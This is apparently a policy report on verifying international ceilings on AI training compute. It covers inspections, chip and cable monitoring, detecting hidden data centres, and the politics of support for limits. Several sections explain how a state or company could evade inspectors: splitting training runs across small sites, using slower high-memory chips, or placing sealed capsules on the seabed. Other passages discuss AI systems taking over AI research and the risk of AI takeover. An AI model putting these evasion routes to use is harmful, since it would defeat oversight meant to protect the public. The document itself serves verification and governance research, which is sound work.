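In *How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide inspectors' work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones as factories make them, and finding hidden ones.

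Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower ceiling makes it much harder to find hidden chips but has less effect on monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips. Inspectors can watch every chip in a known facility and can cut the power if they are still in doubt. New chips come from very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. If governments couldn't track new chips, they could halt production.

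A small hidden facility is hard to find because it looks like many ordinary buildings. But most of the searching would happen at the start of an agreement, because if chip tracking works, no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards.

### Chips and days

MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP gives a convenient rate for comparing the ceilings, about 10^15 operations per second for each chip. Scher and colleagues call the assumptions behind it realistic but optimistic. At that rate, a training run would take the following times:

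| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |

A developer willing to wait a year would need about 32 chips to reach 10^24, 320 to reach 10^25 and 32,000 to reach 10^27. Fewer of the newer, faster chips would be needed. Inspectors usually count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, but Epoch AI warns that this measure isn't well defined and gives only a sense of a cluster's size.

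The table also shows how closely inspectors would have to watch known data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes up only 0.03% of a year's computing, so inspectors enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 would have to account for the other 99.97%. That share falls to 99.7% under a ceiling of 10^25 and about 68% under one of 10^27. Inspectors who visited once a month could catch a run of 10^27 in progress, but they could miss a run of 10^24, which could start and finish in an afternoon. Monitoring known chips therefore gets harder as the ceiling falls.

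### How small a data centre inspectors can find

Satellite analysts recognise large AI data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small would stand out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

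Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Electricity records help somewhat, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents would blend in with millions of mid-sized businesses. An owner can also generate power on site.

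The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer, of a program for recognising data centres from above. The program found every facility over 10 MW in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly guess that clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

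A government that deliberately hides a facility is more likely to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal and describe the whole range as very uncertain. They use sales data to estimate the most chips anyone could be hiding. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect a fuller search would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in 12 days, but a single site holding them all would draw about a gigawatt.

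### On the seabed

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They find that power and cooling are manageable, and that satellites would probably not detect the heat. Construction would be easier to notice, because it takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and there are only about 60 cable-laying ships in the world.

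The main obstacle is repairs, because nobody can reseat a loose connector inside a sealed capsule. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. A state could install a lot of spare hardware, but Teague and colleagues think it would be more likely to build underground or disguise the facility as an ordinary industrial site.

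Repairs matter much less for a small run. If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips and the length of the run, Meta's experience implies five or six interruptions in a run of 10^24 FLOP and more than 5,000 in one of 10^27. A sealed site might complete the smaller run without any repairs.

### What a hidden cluster could do

Inspectors would probably notice a facility large enough to break a ceiling of 10^27 within a year, unless somebody had gone to great lengths to hide it, but they would probably miss one just large enough to break a ceiling of 10^25 or 10^24 in that time.

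Lower ceilings can be broken with fewer chips, which makes violations harder to detect. This is a serious weakness, but lower ceilings are still useful because a dangerous model takes the same amount of compute to train wherever governments set the ceiling. Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP. Someone with 100 hidden chips would need 32 years to train it, but could break a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in four months. Inspectors might miss that violation, but it would do little harm. The safety margin in a low ceiling therefore allows for some failures of detection.

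Efficiency gains use up this margin. If training became ten times more efficient each year, then after two years the same 100 chips could train the dangerous model in four months. More efficient chips would also make a hidden facility harder to find, because it would need less electricity and cooling for the same computing power.

If a ceiling is low enough, no inspectorate could enforce it. A commenter on MIRI's post about its thresholds considers the possibility that 10^20 FLOP is enough to train a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that much computation in about 27 hours. The commenter thinks that a ban on such small runs would be very impractical to enforce and that governments should choose a plan that doesn't depend on one.

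### Checking training or checking use

A government that fears loss of control wants to know what other states and their largest companies are training, what research they are doing, and how they use unreleased models. If it fears misuse, it also needs to know who could copy a finished model, who is using it, and for what.

Existing proposals focus on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them. Seven call for on-site inspectors, but only two would require companies that rent out chips to check who their customers are. Even those checks would not identify the people using a model that a customer ran on the rented chips.

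Training is also easier to check. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while a chatbot's answers are only text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that operators divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. Each group could answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

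This would be a good way to enforce a training ceiling, but it would not stop a user who wants instructions for making a pathogen, because those are text too. It might at least slow down a thief copying out a terabyte of parameters.

To check how people use a model, inspectors would have to know about every copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping the model's parameters in a highly secure data centre and monitoring it closely. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model. Companies already monitor private models for users seeking help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether the companies catch all of these users, or whether the monitoring would become less reliable as models improved.

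A ceiling meant to prevent loss of control can require checks on how AI systems are used as well. An inspector who counted only training compute could miss AI systems taking over AI research, or another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

To verify restrictions on research, MIRI's draft agreement proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and note a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of groups of this size. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them could develop a new method that needs little hardware.

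### Sixteen chips and a memory limit

Loss of control, like misuse, can be a reason to inspect small clusters. MIRI's draft, which is mainly about loss of control, would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, partly because a state or company could split a forbidden training run between many small sites.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering rules. It reports that developers can now spread large training runs across sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they once needed. It warns that if this trend continues, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that controlling AI compute would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic.

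The draft already prohibited split runs, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that its original definition of a small cluster made them too easy to hide. The definition limited computing speed but not memory, so an evader could have used slower chips with plenty of memory. For example, about 50 of NVIDIA's older A100s, in the 80-gigabyte (GB) version, are as fast as 16 H100s but have about 4,000 GB of memory in total. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, so an evader could keep only 16 of those A100s at each unmonitored site.

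Memory matters because each site has to hold a copy of the model, or share one with other sites over a slow connection. MIRI says the new rule would nearly double the cost of secretly training a model as large as today's leading ones and force an evader to use five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs that nobody has tried.

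The simulator also accompanies *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which examines a training run above most regulatory thresholds. The study assumes ordinary home internet connections, which are thousands of times slower than those between servers in a data centre. It also assumes that authorities are looking for such a run by monitoring internet traffic, power use and water use, studying satellite and thermal images, and inspecting suspicious buildings.

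MIRI expects an evader to get caught because a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, technicians would have to visit each one, and somebody would probably report it. This argument is convincing for a run as large as those behind today's leading models, but much weaker for one near MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If splitting the run lost no efficiency, about 2,000 sites of 16 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, 20 could reach 10^25, and two could reach 10^24. Slow connections would raise all these numbers, but a run just above the ceiling might still involve only a few people. MIRI would have to rely on its safety margin to make such a small violation harmless.

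The rule for small clusters thus follows from the low ceiling and the possibility of splitting a run, and would be needed even if no terrorist used AI. It would also be a poor defence against terrorists. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so someone could run one on an unmonitored cluster with 1,280 GB of memory. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. If the memory limit fell with it, to 640 GB, an unmonitored cluster could no longer hold the largest models unless someone compressed them. But inspectors would then have to find even smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because lower limits are harder to enforce.

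### Inspectors inside the companies

Sending inspectors may be the quickest way to check the largest developers. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), both researchers at the Center for AI Safety, propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. Khoja and Hendrycks had previously defended deterrence, and the new proposal keeps it as a fallback if either country refuses inspections.

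Inspectors would be able to enter offices and data centres and question staff. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, which means much of the evidence exists.

With this access, inspectors could check much more than total FLOP. They could see whether the jobs using the most compute were meant to make models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents work on their own and restrict the skills a company develops in post-training. These measures would help more with loss of control than with misuse, which mostly happens outside the company being inspected. To help prevent misuse, inspectors could still test the company's security and its filters for dangerous requests.

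The proposal is extremely intrusive. Choussat and Khoja reply that trade secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, hacking and bribery, so inspections would do companies little harm. They may be right about the leaks, but a government whose companies are ahead would still have reason to protect whatever its rival hasn't stolen. Inspections also raise a misuse concern, because every inspector with wide access is another person who could pass on dangerous information.

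MIRI's draft has some protections against this. Inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the most sensitive sites could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. But a military or intelligence site is also where a government would be most likely to put a secret project, and the automated checks are the least developed part of the system.

Inspectors could also misunderstand what they see. Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI agents could help them read the records, but when METR's investigators tried this after the Hugging Face attack, the AI made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads at each other's bases, but a warhead is easier to recognise than a forbidden experiment. A limit on training compute is closer to the nuclear example than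 Choussat and Khoja's limits on research are, because inspectors can add up operations without judging what an experiment was for.

The lower the ceiling, the more organisations need inspectors. At MIRI's rough estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars, which few companies can afford. Under the lower ceiling, inspectors would also have to cover universities and small firms. Inspectors can only work in declared laboratories. To look for undeclared ones, Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' sales records with the compute at declared sites, then checking satellite images and electricity use.

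### Monitoring through chips and cables

Chip-based monitoring could reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In one design, a secure processor next to each AI chip would save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the work the operator had declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

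In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advances in verification since an earlier report on the subject. They thought it would take another two to five years to develop a system secure enough to use against a capable state that feared getting caught. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives data-centre inspections its highest rating for readiness and chip-based monitoring its lowest, which is for technologies that have no working prototype. Auditors based inside companies get a middle rating, as does protecting model parameters from theft, which matters especially for preventing misuse. The rating for auditors suggests that whole-lab inspection would take more preparation than Choussat and Khoja imply.

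Two governments that don't trust each other also both have to be able to trust a chip-based system. The owner has the chip in its building and could try to extract the secret key that proves the chip's identity. The manufacturer could have hidden a flaw in the design, and nobody could repair it after delivery.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid this problem by monitoring cables instead. Their device would sit between a data centre and the outside world and compute hashes (short digital fingerprints) of all the data passing through. The operator would keep the data. An auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to show, inside a secure facility, that its declared work had produced the matching data. Optical splitters would let each side observe the signals directly, so neither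 would have to trust a processor that the other controlled. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

The device is still a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no other cable or radio link left the building. The device is meant to make it infeasible to secretly get the results of a secret training run out of a declared data centre. It doesn't directly prevent the run itself, and it can't find undeclared data centres. It could help prevent misuse, because an attacker outside the building would need either the parameters or the model's answers. It offers less protection against loss of control, since a government could train a forbidden model and keep using it for research inside the building.

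Secure new chips would help to enforce a high ceiling sooner than a low one. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 32,000 older chips that lack the new controls, and that many would become harder to assemble as they wore out or governments collected them. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only about 32.

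## Who supports limits, and for which reason

Inspectors and secure chips are useful only once governments agree on a limit, and neither the United States nor China has proposed a ceiling on training compute. Many people want AI development to slow down, including campaigners, staff at AI companies and most of the American public. But they don't necessarily want a ceiling, and those who want the same ceiling may have different reasons.

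### Campaigners

The broadest appeal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement cites concerns ranging from the loss of people's economic role and civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

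The statement contains no compute figure, so supporters of different ceilings could sign it. Aguirre, whose institute published the statement, has proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and MIRI has proposed one of 10^24 FLOP.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", OpenAI's term for the attack on Hugging Face. He wants to prohibit superintelligence, and over the years he has proposed two very different ceilings for doing so.

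### Company staff and their employers

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down, and left open when to use them and how much to slow. The phrase "automated AI development" suggests that the signatories were thinking of AI systems taking over AI research, which is closer to loss of control than to misuse.

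Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei took up the same idea in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. None of the three steps requires a limit on training compute. A leading company might also gain from a slowdown that kept its rivals behind, so each company's commitments matter as well as its statements.

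The AI Futures Project gives reducing existential risk as its own reason. It describes four rules that the US government could impose on American companies without waiting for a treaty:

- a temporary pause, in which companies might have to spend all their compute on running models for customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish
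- a ban on using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ended
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company each month, as judged by outside assessors

These rules would slow development without setting a ceiling. Under the second rule, a company could still spend about 5% of its compute on making its models more capable. A company with 100,000 H100s could use 5,000 of them this way, enough to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

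The suggested risk limit of 1% is high. The Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% comes from an example in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. Someone who believed those numbers could just as easily conclude that the companies should stop, and the Project prefers an international agreement if one is feasible.

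Some of these rules could make misuse easier. A minimum share for outside customers would encourage companies to sell more access to their models. Under the nine-month delay, the public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. The Project counts this as an advantage because society would have longer to respond, but criminals would also get the model sooner. The two aims are compatible, since companies could still refuse dangerous requests, but someone who feared only misuse is unlikely to have started with a rule that sends most of the compute to customers.

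### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House uses "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for all AI, while China's State Council uses "AI". Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Neither government specifies in the quoted passages whether an incident means a terrorist's cyber attack or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes.

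On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent described a narrower agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two presidents agreed that people should be involved in any military decision an AI system makes, and that no system should launch a major military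 operation by itself.

The agreement uses the language of loss of control, but it covers how armed forces use finished systems, so either country could honour it while training models of any size. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.

Trump has taken a similar approach at home. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves.

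### Why misuse looks like common ground

People who want more action from the two governments often start with the threat from terrorists and criminals. One example is the Brookings and Tsinghua collection, which came out of a Track II dialogue, where experts from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. In it, Chan argues that both countries have an interest in protecting their infrastructure and public safety from such groups. He suggests that they adopt common safeguards for models and exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts. He also recommends a hotline, because a terrorist might make an attack on one country look like it came from the other.

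Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, agrees that preventing such attacks is no concession to a rival. He would begin with small, well-defined projects on particular dangers, such as AI-assisted intrusion into hospital networks, which could build trust between the two sides without requiring them to agree about politics first. Michael O'Hanlon is less hopeful, because biological laboratories and computers are much harder to spot than missile sites, and governments have never managed to set up a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks measures against misuse will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other.

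Misuse is an attractive shared concern because the two governments can agree to restrain terrorists without giving up anything themselves. Chan's proposals would leave both countries' companies free to train larger models. A ceiling on training compute would be much harder to agree on because it would restrict those companies and the armed forces that want their products. Cooperation against terrorists might build enough trust for a ceiling later, but it could also give both governments an agreement to point to while they carried on as before.

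### Why others oppose limits

On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him calling it almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management. His main objections are that limits would waste the technology's potential and let China catch up.

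Bessent uses the fear of misuse to argue for faster AI development. He told CNBC that American companies needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyber attacks. The US government restricts compute only for China. On 16 November the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres.

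Xi's objection is about access. In July he urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Qi similarly argues that broad restrictions could hold back poorer countries that had no part in creating the danger. China's support for open-source AI conflicts directly with a ceiling against misuse, which would restrict open-weight models.

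The American objection is strong against a limit that applies only to American companies, but much weaker against one that also applies to China, provided inspectors can check it. The strength of the Chinese objection depends on how high the limit is, because developing countries would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP far sooner than one of 10^27.

### The American public

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Another 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it too slow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stayed under human control. Roughly as many said the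 same about protecting workers, but slightly under half said so about competing with China.

This feeling is older than the attack on Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February 2026. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost no one could have given that answer in the Associated Press poll. In July 2023, a survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, found that 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) adds that 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

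None of this amounts to support for a compute ceiling. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want age limits for chatbots, or fewer data centres nearby. People also agree with incompatible policies. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, found that support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%. But their most popular option was slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

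### Surveys that nearly separate the two fears

To learn which fear leads people to support limits, a pollster would have to describe misuse to one random group and loss of control to another, then ask both about the same limit. None of the available surveys does exactly this, though several come close.

Bryson Gillette asked whether particular risks were good reasons not to develop AI as capable as human experts. Of the respondents, 64% said the risk that such systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways was a good reason. The survey didn't ask about terrorists. Its nearest item to misuse was military surveillance and automated weapons, which 61% considered a good reason, and between 59% and 63% said the same of each of the other four risks. When asked about superhuman AI, 66% said the risk of systems that nobody could control was a good reason not to develop it. With a margin of error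 of 2.2 points, these differences are too small to show that people fear one danger more than another.

A 2024 survey for the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach. The question mixes caution, terrorism and foreign rivals, so nobody can tell which of them people were responding to, and the survey had no equivalent question about AI escaping control. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the voters surveyed were somewhat more worried about economic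 disruption than about AI falling out of human control, but misuse was not one of the choices.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they couldn't call everything important.

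Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last. Misuse is therefore the better campaign theme if weapons stand for misuse and existential risk for loss of control. Neither match is exact, because a message about weapons need not involve terrorists, and AI could in principle cause extinction through misuse. The fieldwork also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when loss of control was much easier to dismiss as science fiction.

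AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is the closest thing to an experiment, though its author calls it small and scrappy. About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

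Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, including one about AI giving people catastrophic tools, raised the estimates most. An argument about "competent non-aligned agents" raised them less. In that argument, set out in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, people build capable systems that pursue their own goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to those systems.

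This again slightly favours misuse, but the results are very noisy. With eleven arguments, only about 45 people in the main round would have read each one. Estimates rose by an average of 1.3 points, and 65% of people didn't change theirs. As a dummy argument, AI Impacts included the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

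### One coalition, several reasons

Campaigners can try to unite people with different fears behind the same policy. Engagious, an American firm that studies how audiences react to political messages, tried this with groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then covered the attack on Hugging Face, people using AI to cause a catastrophe or dominate others, and finally AI as a threat by itself.

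The script ended with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and stronger export controls on chips. In the first round, people supported all six whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This is the best evidence for the coalition argument, although focus groups can't show how common a view is.

The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives didn't find convincing. Once Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard, both sides took the larger dangers more seriously. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any rules the United States adopted for itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

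None of the six policies is a compute ceiling, and none requires setting a numerical limit. Two people can support a kill switch while disagreeing completely about when anyone would have to use it, but to agree on a ceiling they must agree on roughly how much compute is too much.

Suppose one group fears superintelligence and wants to cap training compute at 10^27 FLOP. Another fears biological weapons and wants a cap of 5 × 10^23, the cautious figure suggested by OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model. The second group would probably accept 10^27 as better than nothing, unless it thought a weak rule would make everyone complacent. The first group might reject 5 × 10^23 because that cap would prohibit many models the group considers harmless. If the coalition needs both groups, it will tend to settle near the higher number, which would do little to prevent the misuse that the second group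 is worried about.

Supporters also have to agree on when the limit should end. A reliable way to control superintelligence would satisfy some of them, but not those still waiting for better defences against pathogens or for protection of their jobs.

How long the ceiling lasts would depend on the voting rule. If everyone has to agree to remove it, it will last until the most demanding group is satisfied, but if everyone has to agree to renew it, it will lapse as soon as the least demanding group is satisfied. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is closer to the first rule because it requires public support as well as scientific agreement, and the public could withhold support for reasons unrelated to control.

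Campaigning on popular themes raises a similar problem. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children to create public demand for regulation, which they hope will lead to measures that reduce AI risk more generally. But a politician could satisfy worried parents with age checks on chatbots, and worried workers with retraining or better unemployment pay, without limiting training compute. The message test measured which words people found compelling, so it can't show whether those people would support a compute ceiling.
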